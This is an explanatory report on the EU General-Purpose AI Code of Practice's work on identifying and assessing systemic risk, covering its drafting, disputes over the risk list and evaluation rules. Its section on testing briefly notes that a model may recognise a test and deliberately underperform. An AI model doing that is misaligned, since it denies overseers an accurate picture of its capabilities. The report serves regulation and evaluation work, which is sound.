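# Working Group 2 of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: identifying and assessing systemic risk

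## What was Working Group 2, and how did it draft its text?

Working Group 2 was one of four groups that wrote the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) between September 2024 and July 2025. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Code covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people can use for a wide range of tasks. Working Group 2 dealt with the most capable of these models. It had to work out which of their risks count as "systemic" under the Act, and how the models' developers, which the Act calls providers, must assess those risks. Matthias Samwald chaired the group, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs.

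### The legal task

The Code exists because the EU's legislators disagreed about how far to regulate general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy worried that early rules would hold back European start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, while the European Parliament wanted a full legal framework. Zenner and Kutterer, in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, describe a compromise in which the law would contain the obligations, while codes and technical standards would specify them. The Act is therefore brief on the points that Working Group 2 had to cover in detail.

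Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, then, a harm that much weaker models could cause just as easily is not a systemic risk, however serious.

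Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a model falls into the top tier, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

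Providers of such models have four duties under Article 55(1). They must:

- carry out model evaluation with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

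The article does not specify which risks to look for, which tests to run or how thorough to be. Article 56 leaves those details to codes of practice. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, must encourage and facilitate the drafting of these codes. A code should cover the type and nature of the systemic risks, and the procedures for assessing and managing them.

A provider that signs the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while a provider that does not sign must show the AI Office another adequate way of complying. The Commission promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty (Andrews, 2025, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). But *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (Mishcon de Reya, 2025) explains that signing does not bring a presumption of conformity. Under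 the Act, only a harmonised European standard can give a provider that presumption, and the chairs described the Code as a possible bridge until such a standard exists.

The underlying duties bind providers whether or not they sign the Code. They took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

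### The drafters

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who answered an open call in the summer of 2024. Its criteria were expertise, experience, independence (including having no financial interests), and gender and geographical balance. In the call, the European Commission (2024) described their job as synthesising participants' submissions. Zenner and Kutterer expected the role to be larger and called the future chairs "de facto pen holders".

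Samwald, a researcher at the Medical University of Vienna's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, works on using AI in science and medicine and on making it trustworthy. Ziosi studies standards for the most advanced AI at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Zacherl is a systems designer who had worked at DeepMind and at the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

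Thirteen people led the four groups. Working Group 1, under Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert, wrote the rules on transparency and copyright, which apply more widely to general-purpose models. The other three groups dealt only with systemic risk. Working Group 3, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covered technical safeguards, and Working Group 4, under the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, covered governance inside companies.

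Not every clause on risk assessment can be credited to Working Group 2. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) put risk identification, risk analysis and evidence collection under a heading that matched the group's subject, but it listed the systemic risks in a separate section and put assessment by outside experts under governance, the subject of Working Group 4. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) kept much the same arrangement. By the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs had combined the work of Groups 2, 3 and 4 into a single section on safety and security. The three groups' chairs and vice-chairs jointly put their names to the final Safety and Security chapter.

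### Three drafts in ten months

The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025, nine months after the law entered into force. A public consultation over the summer of 2024 drew 427 submissions. Drafting began on 30 September with an online plenary, which nearly 1,000 people attended, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

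| Text | Published | Written comments due | Time to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 days |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | | |

After each draft, the working groups met online, and participants could also comment in writing. The first round of meetings took place in the week of 18 November, days after the first draft appeared. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), participants gave spoken feedback, asked the chairs questions and answered the chairs' own questions in interactive polls. The chairs also received 354 written submissions on the first draft. They presented their work to representatives of the member states on the AI Board, which advises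 on the Act, and to members of the European Parliament.

The second draft came out three weeks after comments on the first had closed, and it received 336 submissions. The Commission scheduled Working Group 2's meeting on the draft for 15 January 2025, the day written comments were due, so participants had almost no time to add anything they learned from the chairs to their comments.

Companies that develop general-purpose models took part in the plenary and the working groups like everyone else, but they also attended separate workshops with the chairs. The AI Office scheduled the first workshop for 23 October 2024, before there was a draft, with one part on systemic risk for Groups 2, 3 and 4 together. The AI Office said in the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) that it held these meetings because providers are the Code's main addressees.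 Under the Chatham House rule, participants could use what they heard but not attribute it to anyone. The AI Office promised to share high-level minutes with the whole plenary.

The chairs wrote in the first draft that they had had "insufficient time" for detailed proposals. In the second, they warned readers not to treat unchanged passages as settled, since "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". The third draft, which the Commission had expected in the week of 17 February, came about three weeks late, and the final text missed the legal deadline by ten weeks. According to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Board and the Commission approved it just before the obligations took effect on 2 August.

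### Which companies the drafters had in mind

In the second draft, the chairs assumed that there would be few models with systemic risk and few providers of them. They added that if this proved wrong, they might have to change the text significantly, for instance by introducing tiers of commitments that put the heaviest burden on the riskiest models. By the third draft, they thought information from the AI Office seemed to confirm the assumption.

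The chairs and vice-chairs said in a closing statement that they had assumed the duties would apply to "only about 5-15 providers". The statement accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), an online edition of the final text. They named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models concerned. They argued on legal as well as practical grounds that the duties should fall on companies at the frontier, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to frontier capabilities.

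The compute threshold, by contrast, is a fixed number. As chips improve and training budgets grow, more models pass 10^25 operations without being close to the best of their time. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would be above the threshold within a few years, though one company may have many of them. A firm well behind the frontier could face duties that the drafters had designed with OpenAI and Google in mind, although the chapter allows simpler compliance for small and mid-sized firms. The chairs asked the Commission to raise the threshold, consider criteria other than compute, focus its enforcement priorities on the frontier, and give providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption.

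The Commission addressed the last point quickly, at least in writing, with guidelines in July 2025 that explain how a provider can rebut the presumption. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the provider must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used.

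The threshold itself has changed more slowly. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do by delegated act, without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, and Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year in February 2026. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models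 to pass the threshold within months. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), a summary of a meeting on 18 November, mentions no change either. The threshold therefore appears to remain at 10^25, and the chairs' assumption about numbers looks weaker than when they made it.

### Complaints about the process

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics, published the fullest criticism on 30 April 2025. *Coded for Privileged Access* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2025) draws on lobby papers and interviews with participants, some of them anonymous. Its main charge is that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" from early in the process.

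The provider workshops were the main example. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported invitees, while about 350 other organisations had no access. Sources told the two groups that the promised minutes never reached the other participants. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the human rights organisation Article 19 recalled officials telling them at that workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

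In the ordinary working group meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance through the online tool Slido, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Audience members could not unmute themselves or write comments, and reacted to speakers with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen to find possible allies.

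Short deadlines made these problems worse for small organisations, which often had only one or two people to follow the whole Code. Participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before seeing the draft under discussion. The legislators were partly responsible for the time pressure, though, and the AI Office had announced the two-week comment period before anyone signed up.

The Commission rejected the central charge. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements, which offered providers the workshops in addition to their place in the plenary. The Commission has a better legal defence, because Article 56(3) lets the AI Office invite all providers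 to help draw up a code, whereas civil society and other stakeholders "may support the process" (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement might be a compromise, since the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society.

The chairs wrote in each draft that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible, and that consultation needed more time. Some participants were satisfied, including the European consumer organisation BEUC, which welcomed the openness of the process in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025). Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, which was true of their numbers but not of their access to the chairs.

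A separate complaint concerned the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, one of the three contractors, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, alleging conflicts of interest. Insiders said the contractors prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, which would have given the contractors some influence over what the chairs read. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, thought the ties were politically problematic but said they did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

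The last stage of drafting was the least visible. After comments closed on 30 March, the chairs published no fourth draft, and the final text appeared more than three months later. Near the end of that period, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access while the text could still change.

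## Which risks count as systemic, and why was the list disputed?

Every version of the Code contained a short list of risks that all signatories must assess. The list shrank from six risks in the first draft to four in the final text.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
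| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, as "loss of human oversight" | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Within loss of human oversight | Within loss of control | Within loss of control |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Number of listed risks | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Automated AI research, the use of models to speed up the development of new models, became part of the risk of loss of control. Discrimination was the only risk removed from the list entirely, which caused the main dispute over Working Group 2's work.

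The descriptions of the risks also changed, especially that of manipulation. In the European Commission's first draft, manipulation covered disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge. The second draft concentrated on election interference and organised campaigns, and the third added large-scale fraud. The final text covers the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who take high-stakes decisions. It mentions harm to democratic processes and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics, so the mandatory list still touches on fundamental rights.

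### Types, nature and sources of risk

The chairs made the list part of a larger taxonomy that separates a risk's type from its nature and sources. The type is the kind of harm, such as a cyber-attack. The nature includes how fast the harm arrives and whether anyone can reverse it. The sources are whatever gives rise to the harm, including the model's features and its circumstances, such as how many people use the model or how easily someone could steal it.

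The taxonomy's sources of systemic risk include capabilities, which are what a model can do, and propensities, which are what it tends to do. The ability to find flaws in a bank's software is a cyber capability, while a tendency to score women's job applications lower than equivalent ones from men is a propensity, discriminatory bias. The chairs added in the second draft that a capability is not a risk in itself, since many on their list are also useful.

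This distinction weakened the case for counting discrimination as a systemic risk. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities, and a model can be biased without being advanced. The European Commission's second draft described discrimination as a risk from "model propensities". It was the only one of the five listed risks that the chairs attributed to propensities alone.

The chairs also changed how they used the nature of a risk, such as whether the harm was intentional, visible or unprecedented. In the first draft, these traits described a risk so that a provider could work out how to assess and reduce it. From the second draft onwards, the chairs used them to help decide which risks were systemic.

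### How the chairs chose the risks

The first draft asked participants which criteria should define a systemic risk. Five weeks later, the second draft set out the considerations behind the chairs' own selection:

- From the Act: the risk fits the main elements of the definition in Article 3(65), including the link to high-impact capabilities.
- From the nature of the risk: the harm arrives quickly, sets off further harms, is very hard to reverse, or allows a few people or events to do great damage.
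- From practice: major international frameworks recognise the risk, providers can meaningfully assess it, and somebody has already shown that at least parts of it can be assessed.

The chairs did not go through these considerations risk by risk, and different considerations favor different risks. Researchers have measured bias in AI models for years, so discrimination does well on the practical considerations. Loss of control does better on speed and irreversibility, but methods for assessing it are much less settled. In the third draft, the chairs dropped the practical considerations, explaining that these might change and could depend on each signatory's situation. They did not connect this to the removal of discrimination in the same draft, but dropping them took away some of the best arguments for keeping that risk.

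The AI Office raised a different concern about the list in a note in the second draft. It pointed out that "systemic risk" is a basic concept of the Act and must mean the same for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code, so some of the criteria and the list itself might belong in the AI Office's own guidelines. This was sensible, because a voluntary document is an odd place to settle the meaning of a binding law. The list nevertheless stayed in the Code, so a provider that refuses to sign has not committed itself to assessing the four risks on it.

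### The dispute over fundamental rights

The chairs explained in a note to the European Commission's third draft that they had shortened the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They wrote that some of the risks they had left out were serious, but that other rules dealt with them better. They named the Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation and the EU's two main laws on online platforms.

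Discrimination moved to Appendix 1.2, a list of other risks "for potential consideration". The list also included risks to privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and the environment, as well as risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The first draft had left open how to treat such material.

Critics said that assessing these risks had become voluntary. The appendix's heading supports that reading, as does the chairs' explanation, which refers to further risks that "providers may choose to assess". But the operative text, Measure II.3.1, required a provider to "additionally select" any other systemic risk that it could reasonably foresee its model posing, if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The practical difference may have been small, since the provider would decide for itself whether these conditions were met.

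In March 2025, eight of the people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, to object. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the law, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council, where the member states sit, during Spain's presidency. The others were current and former members of the Parliament from four political groups. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

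The negotiators argued mainly that the chairs had confused two steps. The Commission first decides whether a model belongs in the top tier, based on the model's capabilities or reach. In their view, the provider of a top-tier model must then assess any risk the model poses to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, but the draft wrongly applied the capability test again to each risk. They compared the Act with the Digital Services Act, under which the largest platforms must assess risks to fundamental rights once designated. They also argued that a code of practice cannot narrow the essential rules of a law, because only the legislature can settle them.

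The wording of Article 3(65) is a problem for this argument. The definition of systemic risk itself includes the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which is also relevant to how the Commission classifies models. The negotiators quoted the part of the definition that lists health, safety and fundamental rights, but left out this earlier phrase. If every risk from a top-tier model counted, the phrase would add almost nothing. Recital 111 also supports the chairs, since it describes systemic risks as resulting from "particularly high capabilities".

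Recital 110 is much more useful to the negotiators because it gives discriminatory content and negative effects on democratic processes as examples of systemic risk. It also lists risks that international approaches have identified, including harmful bias, disinformation and threats to privacy as well as cyber-attacks, CBRN weapons and self-replicating models. In EU law, a recital cannot override an article, but it can guide the interpretation of an unclear article.

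The strictest version of the chairs' reading, that systemic risks can come only from frontier capabilities, could also mean that some designations achieve little. The Commission can place a model in the top tier because its impact is equivalent to that of the most capable models, and under recital 111 reach is an alternative to capability. If the Commission designated a very widely used model that was well behind the frontier, the provider might have no systemic risks to assess under this reading.

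The word "specific" could cover only harms that less capable models cannot cause, or also harms that the most capable models make substantially worse. The article supports the chairs' requirement of some link between a risk and advanced capabilities, but it does not settle how close that link must be. Recital 110 also makes it hard to exclude discrimination as a whole category. On this reading, the third draft's conditional duty was defensible, but its presentation of fundamental rights as a matter for "potential consideration" was not.

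### What rights groups wanted

Civil society organisations made the same legal argument. The digital rights group CDT objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the mandatory list included neither discrimination nor privacy, although recital 110 covers both. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in Working Group 2, told the AI Office that the draft's requirements were moving further from the spirit of the Act and its protection of fundamental rights.

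The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) focuses more on how leaving a risk off the mandatory list affects other parts of the Code in practice. A provider that had not selected discrimination could argue that it need not tell European companies building on its model about that risk. The commitment on outside assessment likewise applied only to systemic risks that the provider had identified. The signatories added that the Code would be a poor basis for future technical standards if it mentioned fundamental rights only for information.

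Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, went further and left the talks on 2 April 2025. According to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*, it complained that the draft had no safeguards for the right to information and that the technology industry had overwhelming influence. Eunews (2025) also reported the withdrawal. The group worried most about deepfakes and mass disinformation. The mandatory risk of manipulation covers some of this, but not false content that spreads without anyone trying to manipulate the public.

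The joint letter also argued that the draft departed from international consensus, because the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI recognises risks to fundamental rights. Academic research supports this view. In December 2024, Risto Uuk and colleagues published a taxonomy of systemic risks from general-purpose AI, based on a systematic literature review. They selected 86 papers from 1,781 documents and used them to identify 13 categories and 50 sources of systemic risk. The categories include loss of control, but also structural discrimination, environmental harm and failures of governance.

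Uuk and colleagues treated systemic risks as large-scale threats to whole societies or economies and did not require each one to be specific to frontier capabilities, so their longer list does not show that the Code omits nine risks it should include. Their literature review also records the risks researchers have written about, which may not be the most likely or most severe. The review does show that structural discrimination is well established in academic discussion of systemic risk, so the chairs' reasons for leaving it out have to rest on the Act's definition and on the existence of other laws.

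### Are some of the listed risks too speculative?

Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, thought the mandatory list was still too long. Two days after the third draft appeared, it argued in *EU AI Act: Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* (2025) that only cyber offence was concrete enough to measure and reduce. It said that plausible scenarios could guide work on this risk, and that collaboration could lower the cost for small developers.

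It objected to each of the other three for a different reason. On CBRN, it cited a study that found current language models and biological design tools posed no immediate risk. On manipulation, it saw no convincing evidence that better models played a major part in problems such as online misinformation. It also complained that developers could decide for themselves what "harmful" and "manipulation" meant, even though their commercial interests might conflict with public health. It considered loss of control closer to science fiction than a plausible hazard, and gave little weight to the research the chairs had cited, most of which came from companies that profit when their models seem powerful.

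Hugging Face worried most about the effect on competition. Without a scientific consensus on how to assess a risk, nobody can prove that they have assessed it properly. A large company can produce test results that look relevant, while a small team that relies on open and collaborative research may have none to show. Hugging Face proposed moving the three risks to the list in Appendix 1.2, at least until the Code's next review.

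The point about unequal burdens is a good one, but it is a stronger case for lighter duties or shared tests than for removing the risks. The factual claims concerned the models of early 2025, which were far weaker than today's. Waiting for a consensus is also risky when the possible harm is a biological attack, and the chairs wrote the precautionary principle into both the second draft and the final text. Recital 110 refers to CBRN weapons and problems of control as explicitly as it does to discrimination, and rights groups and Hugging Face each wanted the Code to give less weight to part of it.

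### The final compromise

The chairs kept the four "specified systemic risks" (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) but rewrote the rules for all other risks. Under one of the two routes in Measure 2.1 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), every signatory must assess all four and cannot exclude one by arguing that it does not meet the Act's definition.

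In the other route, the provider searches for further systemic risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It lists the risks that could stem from its model and be systemic, using general research, information about its own and similar models, incident reports, and any relevant information from the AI Office. It then analyses the nature and sources of these risks and identifies which are systemic.

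Unlike in the third draft, providers must carry out the search for every model, whether or not they already foresee a particular risk. Appendix 1 also contains a longer set of examples that signatories "will draw upon", including non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes, as well as newer entries such as public mental health and the concentration of power. The chairs also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the list of sources. This could help rights groups because it makes it easier to connect some rights risks to what a model can do. An example might be a model that can identify anonymous critics of a government from scattered traces online.

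However, a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities, because the appendix treats all three parts of the definition in Article 3(65) as "essential characteristics". It lists six others as only "contributing" characteristics, including speed, irreversibility, and whether the risk grows with a model's capabilities or reach. The chairs gave fundamental rights more prominence but did not change their view of the law, which they repeated in their closing statement.

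### How a biased hiring model could drop out

Suppose many European employers use recruitment products built on the same advanced model, and the model gives lower scores to applicants with foreign-sounding names. The model's provider must first list possible systemic risks. That list should include discrimination, because non-discrimination is among the examples signatories must draw on.

The analysis of sources also supports including it. Samwald and colleagues list discriminatory bias as a propensity that can give rise to systemic risk, and the number of businesses using a model as another possible source. If enough employers rely on the model, the effect on the EU market could be significant. The bias could also spread along the value chain, since each recruitment product might inherit it from the model. The second draft had given nearly the same example.

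The provider is most likely to exclude the risk when it asks whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Much weaker models can also rank job applications with the same bias, so on a strict reading the provider could conclude that the risk is not systemic, however many people it affects. That conclusion would be harder to reach if the model ran the whole recruitment process on its own, or worked out applicants' ethnicity or health from clues that earlier models would miss, because the harm would then depend much more on what advanced models can do.

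If the provider excludes the risk, the Code does not require it to analyse discrimination as a systemic risk. The AI Office could challenge that decision, and under the chapter, signatories should interpret the appendix in good faith when in doubt. The second draft would have left much less room for dispute, because it required signatories to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as systemic from the start.

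Applicants would still have some protection, because the Act classes AI systems that screen job applicants as high-risk and places separate duties on the companies that make and use them. The chairs had rules of this kind in mind when they shortened the list. But a recruitment company may have little power to inspect or retrain the model its product is built on, and if the bias comes from that model, the provider is usually better able to find and correct it.

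## What must a provider do to assess a systemic risk?

A provider that has identified a systemic risk must work out how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The final chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, requires this full process at least before a model goes on the EU market, and again after certain major changes. During development and after release, the provider also runs lighter, often automated tests, which do not have to meet the chapter's quality rules.

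### From scenarios to an estimate

The provider starts with risk scenarios (Measure 2.2), which describe how a risk might become real. For cyber offence, one scenario might be a criminal gang using the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software. The European Commission's third draft required at least one scenario per risk, each tracing a path from the model to the harm. The final text requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate".

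The analysis itself has five parts, which can overlap and which the provider may have to repeat:

- **Background information (Measure 3.1).** The provider gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, for example from research, past incidents, forecasts, and interviews with experts or affected people.
- **Model evaluations (3.2).** It tests what the model can do and tends to do. Methods include question sets, adversarial testing and "human uplift studies", which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help. Some testing must be open-ended, to find behaviour nobody was looking for.
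- **Risk modelling (3.3).** It uses the scenarios and test results to set out the steps by which the harm could occur.
- **Risk estimation (3.4).** It estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
- **Monitoring after release (3.5).** It keeps collecting evidence from sources such as user feedback, incident reports, and rewards for people who find flaws.

A provider can estimate a systemic risk as a range of probabilities and losses in euros, or just with a word such as "moderate". The third draft would have required providers to use best efforts to put numbers on the mandatory risks. The looser rule makes sense for loss of control, where there are few past cases to calculate from. But one company may call a risk "moderate" that another would call "critical", so the AI Office will find it harder to compare their estimates.

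As part of monitoring, the provider must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### What counts as a good test

Appendix 3 requires evaluations in the full process to produce results that are accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and repeatable by others. The chapter's glossary suggests ways to show this, such as using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions, and checking that the test questions were not in the training data.

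Testers must also try hard to bring out the model's abilities, a process the Code calls elicitation. A model may do badly on a hacking test because it lacks the right tools, refuses to help, or recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. The provider must match the effort that the attackers in its scenarios could make, and test the model with the kinds of tools its customers will use. If its case for release depends on safeguards, it must check whether people can break them.

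Evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The appendix suggests qualifications such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. Teams must also have enough access, computing power, staff and time. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, but a provider that allowed three days for a new kind of test would have to explain why.

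### Relief for "similarly safe or safer" models

Companies often release smaller or slightly altered versions of a model, and repeating every test on each would waste effort. Appendix 2 lets a provider compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The new model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for a given risk if:

- the provider foresees no materially different risk scenario
- the new model scores no higher on simple benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk
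- the provider knows of no other difference likely to increase the risk materially

The provider then does not have to arrange outside evaluation of that risk before release, or give outside evaluators the special access described above. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the provider has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

In the third draft, the chairs worried that a broad definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole". That draft limited the relief to models derived directly from one that had already passed the Code's full process. The final text is broader because it doesn't require the new model to derive from the reference model. It also allows a model released before the chapter's publication to serve as a reference without having gone through the process, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.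 Companies therefore don't have to reassess old products, but some comparisons rest on a model nobody has assessed under the Code. The added test of risk-specific capabilities partly addresses this problem, since a model can be average overall and unusually good at hacking.

### Deciding whether to release

Under Commitment 4, a provider must define risk tiers for each of the four specified risks. The tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, the provider can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

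The provider then compares its findings with these tiers, adding a safety margin in case its tests missed some of the model's abilities, the model improves after release, or users get around its safeguards. If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the provider must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risk again. It may proceed only once it judges both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable.

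The Code does not set the acceptable level of risk. Each provider chooses its own criteria and justifies them. The European Commission's second draft came closer to a common standard. It asked for risk tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible, and for providers to follow any AI Office guidance on what was unacceptable. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the wider point that providers keep significant discretion over how they interpret and carry out their duties under the Act.

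### An invented example: cyber offence

Suppose a company wants to release a new model that is better at hacking than its predecessors. The company, the model and all the figures are made up.

The company's main scenario is that criminals use the model to attack a group of European hospitals. It estimates a yearly probability of 1 to 3 percent and damage of €1 billion to €5 billion, based on past attacks, expert interviews and its own tests. Multiplying the low figures together and the high figures together gives an expected yearly loss of €10 million to €150 million. The Code gives a matrix of percentages and euro amounts as one example of an estimate, but it does not require this calculation.

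The company adapts its tiers from a sample tier in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, wrote the document for a hypothetical developer and drew mainly on the Code. A model reaches METR's sample tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. The invented company's earlier models have already passed that tier, so it sets its next one at 40 hours.

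In tests, the new model manages challenges of 25 hours. That is below the tier, but the company's safety margin is to treat a tier as reached at half its value, here 20 hours. The model therefore needs the higher tier's safeguards. Following METR's sample, the company protects the model against theft and checks the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. It then estimates the risk again:

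| | Yearly probability | Damage | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguards | 1–3% | €1–5 billion | €10–150 million |
| After the safeguards | 0.5–1.5% | €1–5 billion | €5–75 million |

The company has also decided that the top of the range must stay below €100 million. The model fails this test before the safeguards and passes it afterwards, so the company can release it if the other risks and the overall risk are also acceptable. A competitor with a limit of €50 million would have to reduce the risk further. A third company might multiply only the middle values of the ranges, 2 percent and €3 billion, and compare the result, €60 million, with the €100 million limit. The model would then pass even without the safeguards, but the company would struggle to show that it had left a safety margin.

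An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. If the yearly probability stayed at 1 to 3 percent, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years would be about 10 to 26 percent. The company has to justify its limit to the AI Office, but no rule prohibits a limit as high as €100 million.

### Why the numerical targets disappeared

The second draft attached "potential" performance indicators to many of its measures, and the chairs asked for feedback on them. For the highest risk tier, 80 percent of a provider's evaluations were to be state of the art, and 50 percent were to be reproduced by other people or teams. Another indicator measured engineering hours spent on elicitation as a percentage of those spent on the company's largest non-safety project, with a target of 75 percent for the highest tiers.

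The third draft dropped all of these targets. In their notes, the chairs repeatedly called them "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning a provider could meet the number while defeating its purpose. For example, a company with 8 reproduced evaluations out of 20 could reach 50 percent by leaving out four of the others, even if those four were the most informative. The chairs also thought counting engineering hours did not suit the size and structure of many providers. They instead "sharpened the reporting Commitments", according to the European Commission's text of the third draft's commitments.

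The 80 percent target was imprecise, because an evaluation counted as state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as among the best indicators, and people could disagree about which evaluations met that test. The target for reproduction was more useful, because one can usually establish whether somebody has repeated a test. In the final text, reproduction by a third party is one of several ways to show that results are repeatable. The change gives providers more freedom to choose the most informative tests, but it leaves the AI Office without a simple figure to compare across companies.

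The rules on when to test during training changed in a similar way. The European Commission's first draft suggested collecting evidence at every four-fold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for more efficient training methods. The second draft suggested every two- to four-fold increase, or two to four rounds of testing over a 16-fold increase. This range was close to what companies had already promised. In 2023, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework used a two-fold increase and Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy used a four-fold one.

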